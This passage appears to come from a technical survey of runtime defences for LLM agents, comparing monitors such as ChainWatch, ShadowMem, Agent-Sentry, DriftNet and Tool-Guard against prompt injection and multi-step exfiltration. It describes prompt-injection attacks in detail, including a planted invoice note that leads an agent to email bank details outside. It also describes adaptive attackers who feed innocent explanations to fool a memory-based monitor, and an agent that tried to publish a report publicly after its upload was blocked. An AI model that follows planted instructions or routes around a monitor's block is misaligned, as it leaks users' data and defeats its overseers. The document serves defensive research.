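*NEXUS* reports the most striking figures on session state. Its developers wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which contain a turn where the monitor should step in. The monitor caught none of these turns when it judged each turn separately. With memory of the session, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless sessions.

The memory has four simple features: the sensitive items exposed and permissions gained so far, the number of repeated unsafe attempts, and the total cost of the session. In one test session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and sends the contents to an outside address. The last call looks like a plain network request, but the memory already lists the file as exposed. In another session, the monitor blocks three attempts to delete a file, and the agent then tries to read sensitive data. Because the monitor has counted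 the earlier unsafe attempts, it asks for confirmation before the read.

The features closely match the test categories. Of the 95 unsafe sessions, 35 involve sending out data from an earlier step, and 20 involve reading sensitive data bit by bit. The list of exposed items suits both. Another 20 involve rising privileges, which the permission list would record, and the final 20 involve repeated unsafe attempts, which the monitor counts directly. Only the cost total has no matching category. Since the same people wrote the features and the sessions, catching all 95 mostly confirms that the memory works as they intended. It doesn't show how many attacks written by other people the memory would catch.

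The score of 0 out of 95 also results from how the sessions were built, because no single critical turn contains the full unsafe pattern. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that the monitor failed because it lacked memory and that it already had most of the rules it needed. The 25 harmless sessions are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 14%.

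### ChainWatch

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, set out a more elaborate matcher, which they have designed but not built. It would sit between the agent and its tools and read every call and response. It sorts the calls into six stages of an attack:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the agent lists the available tools and tries several in quick succession.
2. **Trust building:** the calls look ordinary and involve little sensitive data.
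3. **Injection:** a tool's output contains instructions, or its description doesn't match what it does.
4. **Escalation:** the agent moves from reading to writing, and the data becomes more sensitive.
5. **Lateral movement:** the agent reaches other servers or edits the settings that control which tools an agent uses.
6. **Exfiltration:** the agent reads data and then sends it out.

ChainWatch describes each tool call with 20 numbers. Five give the call's class, one scores how sensitive its arguments are, and four describe data flow, including whether the call uses data from an earlier one. Three cover timing, such as the interval since the previous call. The other seven record warning signs in the tool's output, such as commands, encoded data or a change in the tool's definition.

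A hidden Markov model then assigns a stage to each call. This is a statistical model for situations where one can observe a series of events but not the condition that produced them. In this case, the 20 numbers are observable and the stage of the attack is hidden. For stages *s*₁ … *sₙ* and observations *v*₁ … *vₙ*, the model computes

*P* = π(*s*₁) *B*(*s*₁, *v*₁) × *A*(*s*₁, *s*₂) *B*(*s*₂, *v*₂) × … × *A*(*sₙ*₋₁, *sₙ*) *B*(*sₙ*, *vₙ*)

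where π(*s*₁) is the probability that a session starts in stage *s*₁, *A* is the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and *B* measures how typical the observed numbers are of a stage. The usual method selects the series of stages with the highest *P*.

The same call can get different labels depending on the stage of the previous call. Suppose, with invented values, that *B* for an email with an attachment is 0.5 under exfiltration and 0.1 under trust building. If the previous call was escalation, and the probabilities of moving to those two stages are 0.3 and 0.05, the products are 0.15 and 0.005, so the email is labeled exfiltration. If the previous call was trust building, and the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.6, the products are 0.005 and 0.06, so it is labeled trust building.

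Five rules check the resulting stages over a sliding window of ten calls. Narayan and colleagues chose ten because the attacks they studied took four to seven calls.

| Rule | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Access to sensitive data directly after reconnaissance | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data flow involving two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A late-stage read, then within five calls a send that carries the data | Block |
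| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A change of configuration at stage 4 or later | Block |

Narayan and colleagues report no measured detection rate. They traced five published or illustrative attacks through the design by hand, assigning the features and stages themselves. In the clearest case, an attacker plants instructions in a public GitHub issue. The agent lists the repositories, reads the issue, reads a private file and then publishes the file's contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code), which triggers R3.

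Two of the other cases don't fit the rules as written. In one, a messaging tool changes its own definition after the user approves it and then redirects the user's messages. The trace ends in a critical alert from R4, but R4 only issues warnings, so the redirection would continue until somebody read the warning. In the other, a bank fraud, R3 supposedly blocks the transfer, although the agent's only reads are at stages 1 and 2.

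The stage model also has no stage for legitimate work. All six stages belong to an attack, so an accounts agent doing honest work would have to be labelled "trust building" or something worse. The model treats jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, which would make it less likely to assign the labels that trigger R4. Training the model on real traces might fix both problems, and the developers say its probabilities still have to come from such data. All five of their cases are attacks, so the cases provide no evidence about false alarms. Narayan and colleagues expect R2 to flag some legitimate work that spans several services.

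The method comes from intrusion detection, which looks for attacks on computers and networks. Narayan and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend that covered 181 ways of detecting multi-step attacks, and work by Holgado and colleagues (2020) that used hidden Markov models to predict the next stage of an attack from security alerts. A later system called KAIROS, unrelated to the prompt injection defence of that name, analysed records of activity across a whole computer. Reading events as a sequence carries over well to agents, but it may be less accurate there, because Holgado and colleagues started from alerts, which another program had already found suspicious, whereas ChainWatch has to start from every ordinary tool call.

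### When the honest run matches too

Narayan and colleagues say that their rules target sequences that don't appear in harmless work, but even a harmless run of the invoice example contains a private read followed within five calls by a send that carries the data. The run also moves from reading to writing with increasingly sensitive data, so ChainWatch would probably label it as escalation, and R3 would block the report.

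The attack differs only in its recipients, so the rule needs to check them. The next table shows the effect of adding conditions to the rule. The last row covers the variant in which the employee asks the agent to send the report to the company's outside auditors.

| Session | Private data read, then sent | … to an outside address | … that the goal record doesn't list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to the user | Flag | No flag | No flag |
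| Report also goes to "audit" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| User asked for it to go to the auditors | Flag | Flag | No flag |

A rule about outside addresses may be enough for an agent that only writes internal reports. But an accounts department deals with suppliers and auditors every day, so a matcher used there needs the goal record to tell theft from routine work.

With that last condition, the pattern contains an alignment check on recipients, but it may still help decide which calls to examine more closely. *NEXUS* reports a median of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, far less than a model-based alignment check needs. A system could run the pattern matcher on every call and use a model only when private data is about to leave. The pattern can also help when the goal record doesn't list a recipient, since an unlisted recipient is more worrying after the agent has read bank details than after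 it has looked up the weather.

### A memory for goals and patterns

ShadowMem combines the two defences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, named it after the shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses to which a running program must return. ShadowMem keeps a short written memory of anything in the session that matters for security, including what the user wants and which known attack patterns the session resembles. It works in two steps:

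*mₜ* = *M*(*mₜ*₋₁, *sₜ*₋₁) and decision = *J*(*aₜ* | *mₜ*)

A memory manager updates the memory with the previous step, and a judge then uses that memory to approve or reject the proposed action. One small model, trained on labelled traces, fills both roles. Because the judge doesn't reread the whole trace each time, total computation grows in proportion to the length of the session. Rereading it at every step of a 100-step session would mean processing about 5,000 steps in total.

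Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on STAC attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded. With ShadowMem, 8.3% succeeded, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 attacks, two of which succeeded, and 18 harmless tasks. With a judge trained in the same way but without the memory, 16.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks.

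Training was essential. An untrained version with the memory stopped every attack, but only because it rejected everything the agent tried to do.

The second set of tests used prompt injections on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with three models as agents. The average attack success rate fell from about 54% to 0.4%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell by less than two percentage points. Wang and colleagues then removed each reference from the memory, one at a time. The injection results in this table are for GPT-4o mini.

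| What the memory tracks | STAC attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed | Injections that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent and attack patterns | 8.3% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| Attack patterns only | 12.5% | 83.3% | 7.5% | 51.4% |
| User's intent only | 20.8% | 88.9% | 1.4% | 56.8% |

Knowing the user's intent helped more than the attack patterns did against injections, because the attacker was pulling the agent away from what the user wanted. The patterns seem to have helped more against STAC, which makes sense when the user is the attacker and the stated intent is a cover story. However, the gap between 8.3% and 20.8% is probably only three attacks. Knowing the user's intent also reduced false alarms in both tests.

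Wang and colleagues also tested ShadowMem against attackers who knew its design and prompts and adapted to them. These attackers tried to plant false entries in its memory, order the judge to approve everything, or both. The success rate of STAC attacks stayed at 8.3% with either method alone and rose to 12.5% with both. The memory usually recorded orders to approve everything as warning signs.

The researchers then let the attacker read the judge's reasons and the memory after each rejection, and replaced the attack program with a much stronger one. Success rose to 25.0%, or about six attacks. The attacker stopped giving orders to the monitor and instead supplied innocent explanations for the facts the monitor was about to record, such as why a confidential file no longer mattered. The explanations concerned things outside the session, so nothing in the trace could contradict them.

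The same attackers never succeeded with planted injections. The injected text arrived through tool results, while the user's request in the memory remained accurate. This is good evidence for keeping a record of the user's goal alongside the attack patterns, although the training data included the same kinds of injection as the test.

### Long chains, broad tools and missing patterns

A matcher that only checks a window of recent actions can miss an attack whose steps are far apart. The agent in the invoice example opens every invoice separately, so in a month with 40 invoices it might read the planted note 30 calls before it sends the email. With a window of ten, ChainWatch could still connect the email to the purchase orders the agent had just read, but not to the note. Narayan and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the size of the window, but an attacker wouldn't need to know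 it in this case, because the agent's ordinary work separates the note from the email.

A matcher can instead keep its state for the whole session, as *NEXUS* does, but this causes more false alarms. In the rule *NEXUS* describes, any sensitive item on the exposed list can trigger an alarm when the agent later sends something. If the agent reads one sensitive file in the morning, the matcher might flag every email the agent sends for the rest of the day.

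ShadowMem's written summary is a compromise, but it can also lose information. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long memories during training, the success rate of STAC attacks rose from 8.3% to 20.8%. Their longest attacks lasted 24 turns, but coding sessions can be far longer.

A shell runs whatever command the agent types, so a single call can read a file, copy it and upload it. ChainWatch gives each call exactly one class, so it would probably label the whole command "execute", and R3 would have no separate read and send to match. *Tether* gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that contains a copy of protected data. The rule can follow the data exactly when writing and copying are separate tools, but with a general shell it has to work from the text of each command and is only approximate. An operator who wants reliable matching therefore has a reason to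 give the agent narrow tools, even though a shell is more convenient.

Matchers also miss patterns that nobody has written down. Wang and colleagues mention AgentTrust, a system that compares each session with seven predefined attack chains. It would miss any attack that didn't resemble one of the seven. The patent example from Li and colleagues is one such attack, because the agent sends nothing out, gains no permissions and stays on one system. To catch the last step, a matcher would have to detect that the ZIP file held the only copy of the document. An engineer could easily write that rule after seeing the attack. The rule requiring approval for every irreversible action is more general and might catch the attack the first time it is used, but in this example the person giving approval could be the attacker.

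Operators can avoid writing some patterns by combining the policies of the tools themselves. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), each tool's policy sets a control to allow, restrict or deny, and the strictest setting among the tools in the chain applies to the whole session:

*L*(*c*) = max(*l*₁(*c*), *l*₂(*c*), …, *lₙ*(*c*))

where *lᵢ*(*c*) is the level that tool *i* sets for control *c*. If the accounts system denies outside transmission, the denial also covers the email tool, and the copy to "audit" fails without anyone having described the attack. So does a report that the user wants to send to the auditors. This method also can't protect the patent application unless some tool's policy restricts deletion.

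In other cases, no pattern could work because the harmful and harmless sequences are the same. *NEXUS* tests a monitor on AgentHarm, a benchmark that often pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same tools. The monitor received the planned tool calls but not the text of the request. It flagged about 70% of the harmful plans and 68% of the harmless ones, as calculated from its precision of 50.8% and recall of 70.5% on 176 requests of each kind.

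## Learning to recognise hijacked sessions

A hand-written pattern catches only the attacks its author anticipated. The alternative is to train a detector on recorded traces. The detector can learn from harmless traces alone and flag sessions that differ from them, or it can learn from both harmless traces and labelled attacks and look for what distinguishes them.

Harmless traces are easy to collect because a working agent produces them every day. A detector trained on them might flag an attack nobody has seen before, but it will also flag unusual honest work and miss attacks that look like ordinary work. In the invoice example, the honest run and the attack use the same tools in the same order, so a detector that had learned only the order of calls would let step 5 through. If it had also learned where recipients' addresses usually come from, it might flag an address taken from an invoice,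 but not if the agent handles accounts and often writes to suppliers at the addresses on their invoices.

Labelled attacks help a detector learn which unusual behaviour indicates an attack, but few companies have thousands of recorded attacks on their own agent. Researchers therefore generate attacks to train on, and the detector may learn patterns specific to the way those attacks were generated.

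### Agent-Sentry's graphs of past runs

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use both harmless traces and attacks. They assume that an agent built for one job uses its tools in a limited number of ways. Their system records every tool call in a run and stores four facts about each argument:

(name, value, sources, derivation)

The sources are the user's request or earlier calls. The derivation records whether the agent copied the value word for word, worked it out from the sources or made it up. At step 5 of the invoice example, the entry for the copied address would list `read_invoice` as its source. These entries link each call to the calls that supplied its values, which turns the trace into a graph.

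The first version of Agent-Sentry, from March 2026, extracts three kinds of pattern from past runs:

- which reading tools the agent had used before an action
- which action followed which
- where each argument of an action came from

It then sorts the patterns into three graphs by whether they occurred only in harmless runs, only in attacks, or in both. In the published excerpts for a banking agent, making a payment after reading a file is in the mixed graph, since users do ask agents to pay bills stored in files. Setting a new password copied from a file occurs only in attacks.

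When the agent proposes an action, the system looks up its patterns. It allows the action if the patterns are harmless and blocks it if they are attack patterns. If the patterns are mixed or new, past runs don't show whether the action is safe, so the system asks a language model whether the user requested this kind of action. The model receives the user's request and the names of the proposed tool and the tools used so far. It doesn't see tool results, so instructions planted in them can't reach it.

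The model also doesn't receive the tool call's arguments. In an example from Sequeira and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find the rent in a lease file and transfer it, but an attacker has added a new account number to the file. The model receives the same input as it would without the attack, so it approves the transfer. Step 5 could pass in the same way. The graphs would block the email if addresses from invoices had occurred only in attacks. If they had also occurred in honest runs, the model would compare a request for an email with a proposed `send_email` and approve it.

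A revised version gives the model more to read, and uses it less often:

1. A classifier turns the graph into 17 numbers and estimates the probability that a call is malicious. Below 0.33 the call runs, and from 0.66 upwards the system blocks it.
2. For calls in between, the system compares recipients, account numbers and similar values with those in past harmless runs, and checks whether they came from a trusted source.
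3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model reads the user's request, the call, the sources of its arguments and short excerpts of the outside text that supplied them.

In the third stage, the model checks whether a value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives orders or claims authority. The note in the invoice gives an order, so the model should block the copy to "audit". If the invoice only listed "audit" as the usual contact for disputes, the address would count as ordinary content and the email might go out. Sequeira and colleagues concede that the test is unreliable against a forged invoice that looks like a real one. Unlike in the first version, the model also reads text that an attacker may have written.

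### What Agent-Sentry blocks

The revised benchmark contains 5,380 traces from seven agents, of which 3,299 are harmless and 2,081 are successful attacks. A language model wrote the users' tasks, and the injections come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar test environment with more open-ended tasks. The first version used an earlier benchmark with four agents, so the rows below aren't directly comparable across versions.

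| Version | Harmless sessions allowed | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, graphs built from all the traces | about 94% | about 6% | 90.5% |
| First, graphs built from half the traces | about 79% | about 21% | 92.5% |
| Revised, tested on traces left out of training | 96.4% | 3.6% | 96.8% |

The second row shows the results when the system has seen only part of an agent's normal work. It blocks one harmless session in five. It also blocks slightly more attacks, probably because it sends more actions to the language model instead of allowing them because they match a familiar pattern.

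The learned part of the revised system contributes more speed than accuracy. When the language model judged every action on its own, it allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system, but it took 2.4 seconds per session. In the full system, only 3.1% of decisions go to the language model, and the average delay is 0.07 seconds. The language model's sensitivity to its prompt is also a good reason not to rely on it for every decision. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

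The graphs rely on the agent to report where each value came from, so a hijacked agent could falsely claim that the "audit" address came from the user. The system searches the outside text for the value and would probably find the address in the invoice, but Sequeira and colleagues say such checks reduce the reliance on accurate reports from the agent without removing it.

### Why a detector needs resisted attacks and look-alikes

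Agent-Sentry's benchmark counts a trace as an attack only if the attacker succeeded, and as harmless only if the agent could not have read an injection. It therefore has no sessions in which the agent read an injection and ignored it. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) introduces a training set that includes such sessions. The set contains 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents, and each of the 71,024 steps is labelled. A step is benign, an injection point (the agent reads a planted instruction and later acts on it), hijacked (the action serves the attacker) or a failed injection (the agent reads the instruction and refuses).

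Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the traces. Its instructions specified the order of the labels for each class of trace, and a program rejected output with missing fields, tools from the wrong domain or a label sequence that didn't fit the class. The successful attacks follow three patterns. In 3,136 of them, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In 1,500, the agent obeys the injection for one or two steps and then recovers. In the other 900, the agent continues the user's task, takes one step for the attacker, and then resumes the task.

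The 1,500 resisted attacks are there to train a detector to distinguish attempted hijackings from successful ones. An operator who can't tell them apart might undo a session in which the agent did everything right. The 1,500 look-alikes are harmless sessions with suspicious content, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. This request is similar to the invoice example, but the address is legitimate.

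Without the resisted attacks and look-alikes, a detector could score well by looking for alarming words. Pinjari and Saint-Germain searched the traces for 26 terms such as "transfer" and "audit". At least one term appeared in 71.0% of successful attacks and only 23.9% of ordinary harmless traces, but also in 94.7% of resisted attacks and 97.3% of look-alikes.

A language model made this mistake when the researchers used it to check the data. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes, often citing suspicious content. The researchers therefore audited 1,200 traces by hand, 200 from each of six groups (the three attack patterns and the three other classes). They counted a trace as correct only if every step had the right label, and 99.6% passed. Most errors were steps labelled hijacked that were only loosely connected to the planted instruction. Earlier manual inspection had shown that a first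 draft of the instructions produced correct attack labels less than one time in ten, so the researchers rewrote the instructions before generating the final set.

### DriftNet and the point of entry

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model on these traces. It reads the log of a session and produces a verdict on the whole session along with a label for every step:

1. An existing language model, which the researchers left unchanged, turns the text of each step into 768 numbers. The text includes the tool, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the result.
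2. A program adds four numbers about email and web addresses in the arguments, including whether any lie outside the user's contacts and their organisations.
3. A small neural network compares every step with all the others, both earlier and later.
4. One output gives the probability that the session was hijacked, and the other gives the label for each step.

The trained part has fewer than two million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of some language models that do similar work.

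The step labels are most useful after an attack. For the invoice session, the right output would mark step 2 as the injection point and step 5 as hijacked. An investigator would then know which document to distrust and which email had leaked the data. With only a verdict of "hijacked", in a month with 40 invoices, they would have to search all 40 for the note. The labels also show which actions to undo.

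Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet once, on 1,722 traces whose task templates didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with a simple statistical model that used six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words. The table gives the share of sessions each one flagged.

| Type of session | Simple model | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, every later step hijacked | 90.2% | 99.8% |
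| Attack, agent recovers | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Attack, one delayed step | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 17.0% | 0% |
| Look-alike | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary harmless session | 9.0% | 1.5% |

Overall, DriftNet caught 98.5% of attacks with a precision of 98.2%. It found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked sessions. The steps it marked as hijacked had an average overlap of 0.979 with the steps labelled as hijacked. Overlap here is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

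### Reasons to discount the scores

Finding the entry point is easier in this data than it would be in real sessions. According to the figures in Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the injection comes at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at step 2 in all but three of the other 2,400 attacks. Someone who knew only which pattern an attack followed could therefore identify the entry point about 95% of the time.

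The agents in the data also explain themselves unusually well. An agent that resists an attack writes an average of 54 words about why, while the average piece of reasoning in the corpus is 79 characters long. An agent that recovers from a hijack has to state in its reasoning what went wrong. DriftNet takes this reasoning as input, so its perfect score on resisted attacks and its large gain on partial hijacks may depend partly on remarks that a real agent wouldn't make.

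Another shortcut came from how the researchers produced the traces. They ran the jobs for different classes at the same time, and in four of the five domains many jobs generated their own sets of people and companies, so a company name can reveal the class. A program that only looked up which class each set of names usually belonged to was right about 86.9% of the test sessions, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the most common answer. DriftNet also reads the names, but in the email traces all the classes share the same people and companies. There, DriftNet caught 98.7% of the attacks and flagged 0.5% of the other sessions, so it can't have relied on names alone.

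DriftNet missed 12 attacks, eight of which had one delayed step. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reasonably attribute these misses at least partly to errors in the data. Nine bad labels among 775 attacks is already an error rate of 1.2%, so the rate for attack labels is probably somewhat higher than the 0.4% found in the audit.

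Real traces would resolve most of these doubts, but they are scarce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists realistic trace benchmarks among the field's open challenges.

DriftNet would probably flag step 5 of the invoice example, though not necessarily for a good reason. In the training data, 53.7% of attacks send something to an outside recipient, compared with about 10% of harmless sessions. One invented domain, `ext-audit.com`, appears in the addresses named by 28.9% of the planted texts, so an outside "audit" address would closely resemble those in the training attacks. DriftNet might also flag the email if the employee had asked for the report to go to the company's outside auditors. The instructions for the look-alikes required recipients inside the company, so the training data contained few legitimate emails of this kind.

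The order of steps in the session might also cause trouble. In the invoice attack, two harmless steps follow the injection, and the session ends with the hijacked step. No attack in the training data has this pattern, because every delayed attack there includes at least one more harmless step after the hijacked one.

DriftNet reads finished logs, so it can't block an action, and its verdict would arrive after the email had been sent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on the log as it grows, but they haven't tested this.

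### Fixed workflows and open-ended assistants

A learned baseline suits an agent that does the same job repeatedly. If the accounts agent compares invoices every month and always sends the report to the same few people, a new recipient is easy to notice. Sequeira and colleagues designed Agent-Sentry for such agents and exclude general assistants like Alexa. A general assistant might book a flight in the morning and edit a spreadsheet in the afternoon, so there is little normal behaviour to learn. A strict baseline would flag much of its legitimate work, and one loose enough to allow that work would also let many attacks through.

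Hijacked sessions can be hard to recognise even when an agent has a narrow job. The revised Agent-Sentry blocked 8.2% of harmless sessions for an agent that works on GitHub and 6.3% for a shopping agent, compared with at most 3.0% for the other five agents. These two agents often have to use values from outside text, such as a bug report or a product page, and injections also supply their values through outside text. An accounts agent that pays invoices would have the same problem, because the account numbers come from the suppliers.

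The baseline also needs enough traces. A classifier trained mainly on the small set of tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which included only 11 harmless shopping sessions, let through just 36% of the shopping agent's harmless work. Eleven hand-written rules about where values come from, combined automatically using the same traces, let through 73%. A company with a new agent may therefore do better with rules until it has collected more sessions. It could also train on harmless traces alone, as the detector Trajectory Guard does, and add attacks later. Somebody has to check the traces first, because the detector would learn to treat any attack left among them as normal.

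A detector trained on attacks from many domains suits an open-ended assistant better, because it doesn't need a history of one agent's habits. But DriftNet still needs a list of the user's contacts to decide who counts as an outsider, and people often ask an assistant to write to somebody new. The goal record would show that the user asked for that email, even though the recipient isn't on the list.

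## Responding to a flag: block, re-plan or ask a person

When a monitor flags a tool call, the system has to decide how to respond. If it cancels step 5 of the invoice example, the bank details stay inside the company but the employee doesn't get the report. Emailing the report only to the employee would be better, and the system can either re-plan on its own to do that or ask the employee.

### Choosing a response

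| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | The operator never allows the action | The user's task may stay unfinished |
| Block it, tell the agent why and let it retry | The agent probably made a mistake, and a safer route exists | The agent may reach the same result another way |
| Plan again without the suspect text or tool | The action came from material the task doesn't need | The agent may lose useful facts too |
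| Ask a person | The action could be legitimate, and only the user knows | People approve many harmful actions |
| End the session | The agent keeps trying flagged actions, or planted text has spread through its context | Work stops halfway |

Whether to block, re-plan or ask a person depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and whether a trusted source requested it. If the agent saves a draft in the user's own folder, the user can delete it, so a mistake does little harm and isn't worth an interruption. Nobody can take back an email to an outsider, so an interruption is easier to justify. If the only instruction to take an action appears in an invoice, the system can usually drop the action without asking, since the user loses nothing they requested.

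Step 5 is irreversible, reaches outside the company and uses an address found only in an invoice. The system should therefore block it and re-plan without the note, and it doesn't need to ask anyone. If the employee had written "copy in whoever handles disputes", the system should ask the employee, who is in the best position to tell whether the address is the one they wanted or might be an attacker's.

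The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* returns "unknown" when its records are too incomplete to trace the source. Blocking every unknown case is safe, but it also prevents the agent from finishing some harmless tasks. In a test with some of the records missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of them. The paper suggests sending unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

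### Letting the agent try again

Blocking alone can prevent a lot of harm. When the same monitor blocked everything it flagged or couldn't trace, the number of attacked runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

Claude Code blocks a flagged call and lets the agent continue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is present. At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured, a harmless session would need about 5,000 checked calls to reach 20 denials,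 so the 20-denial limit should rarely stop harmless work.

An agent that looks for another way to complete a task may find a worse one. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked that too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when the agent can reach the same result another way. A user who refuses the copy to "audit" probably doesn't want the agent to upload the file for "audit" to download either. It would make sense to store the refusal in the goal record as a limit on the effect, such as "no outside recipients", so that it covers more than one call.

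The reason for a denial can also help an attacker. Someone who planted a note in an invoice normally never sees the reason, but a malicious user does. Attackers did better against ShadowMem when they could read its reasons and also had a stronger attack program.

### Planning again without the suspect material

When IntentGuard traces an instruction to untrusted text, it can either ask the user to confirm the instruction (alert mode) or mask the text and run the model again (recovery mode). In the invoice example, masking would remove the note but leave the amounts, so the agent could still finish the report and send it to the employee.

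Kang and colleagues tested mainly the recovery mode. Under their strongest attack, Qwen3-32B completed 68.7% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo with IntentGuard, compared with 46.4% without it. On the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, it completed 69.5% with IntentGuard and none without it. They didn't test how well users respond to alerts. Alert mode is still necessary for a request like "complete the tasks on my to-do list", because masking the instructions in the list would remove the task.

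Masking also has to happen before the agent repeats the note's claim in its own reasoning. Once it has, it is better to restart from a point before the agent read the invoice, or to end the session.

Tool-Guard handles a different source of planted text. Shi, Wang and colleagues developed it for attacks on tool descriptions. An attacker might edit the description of a backup tool so that it tells the agent to email account details to an outside address before any bank transfer. The agent may then misuse the email tool without ever running the backup tool. As Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, describe it, Tool-Guard works as follows:

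1. It divides the tools into two lists. All of them start on the ordinary list, and the "influenced" list is empty.
2. A model plans the next call once for each list and sees only the descriptions on that list. It can also answer that no tool there is suitable.
3. Before the chosen call runs, one check asks whether the tool fits the task, and another whether the arguments come from the user's request or earlier results.
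4. If either check fails, the tool moves to the influenced list and the model plans again, up to twice for the same call.

In the backup example, the email tool would move to the influenced list, away from the description that caused the misuse. The agent could still send an email if the user's task required one.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, including two reduced versions of the defence.

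| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.3% | 76.3% | 54.6% |
| Checks only | 2.1% | 55.7% | 26.8% |
| Checks, with influenced tools hidden | 3.1% | 62.9% | 41.2% |
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.1% | 72.2% | 58.8% |

The checks alone stop the attacks, and the separate lists let the agent finish its work afterwards. This is the best evidence here for re-planning rather than just refusing. GPT-4o's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.3% to 72.2%, but its scores varied by about four points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance. Across five models, at most 2.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system.

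Shi and colleagues describe the remaining attack success on Agent Security Bench as negligible for five OpenAI models, but they give no exact figures, only a chart. They measured token use and running time only on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent without attacks and 1.39 times as many under attack, which they round to 1.5. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long.

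Shi and colleagues describe separate planning queries, but their published prompt gives the model both lists at once, with an instruction not to mix them, so the separation may have been weaker than described. Tool-Guard would probably miss the invoice attack, because its second check explicitly treats a recipient who appears in earlier tool results as not suspicious, and the "audit" address appears in an invoice.

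### Asking a person

When the system asks a person to decide, the prompt has to give them enough information to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Microsoft published advice on approvals in June 2026, after its testers had repeatedly got past them. It recommends that operators:

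- break compound actions into parts before asking for approval
- write the summary from the actual tool calls, not from the agent's description of them
- require stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo or reach further
- watch how often the agent asks, and in what pattern

Microsoft also recommends fixed rules for when the system asks a person, so that an attacker can't manipulate a model into not asking. The post reports no tests of this advice, but other research supports parts of it.

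The evidence is clearest for writing the summary from the tool calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case close to the invoice example. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address but leaves it out of its description of the email. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the email when they saw that description, and all refused it when trusted software wrote the summary from the call. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the software's summaries. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. None of the approvers were people, so the result doesn't show how often an employee would notice the extra address.

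Splitting step 5 into the email to the employee and the copy to "audit" would let the employee accept one and refuse the other. But a compound action passes review because each part looks harmless, and smaller parts may look even more harmless. The prompt should therefore let the employee decide on each part separately, but show the evidence for all the parts together.

A prompt that shows only the step might look like this:

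> **Allow the agent to send an email?**
>
> To: you
> Copy: audit@disputes-desk.example
> Attachment: mismatches.xlsx
>
> Options: Allow, Deny

A prompt that shows the chain and the source of the address could look like this:

> **Send your mismatch report outside the company?**
>
> You asked: "Compare this month's invoices with our purchase orders and email me the mismatches."
>
> Outside recipient: audit@disputes-desk.example. The address comes from a note in a supplier's invoice, which the agent read at step 2. You did not mention it.
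>
> Attachment: mismatches.xlsx, which the agent created at step 4. It contains suppliers' bank details from the invoices.
>
> Effect: the outside recipient would get the bank details. You cannot undo this.
>
> Options: Send to me only, Send to both, Cancel

The second prompt requires a system that accurately tracks where addresses and file contents come from. A confident but wrong summary could persuade a user to approve an attack.

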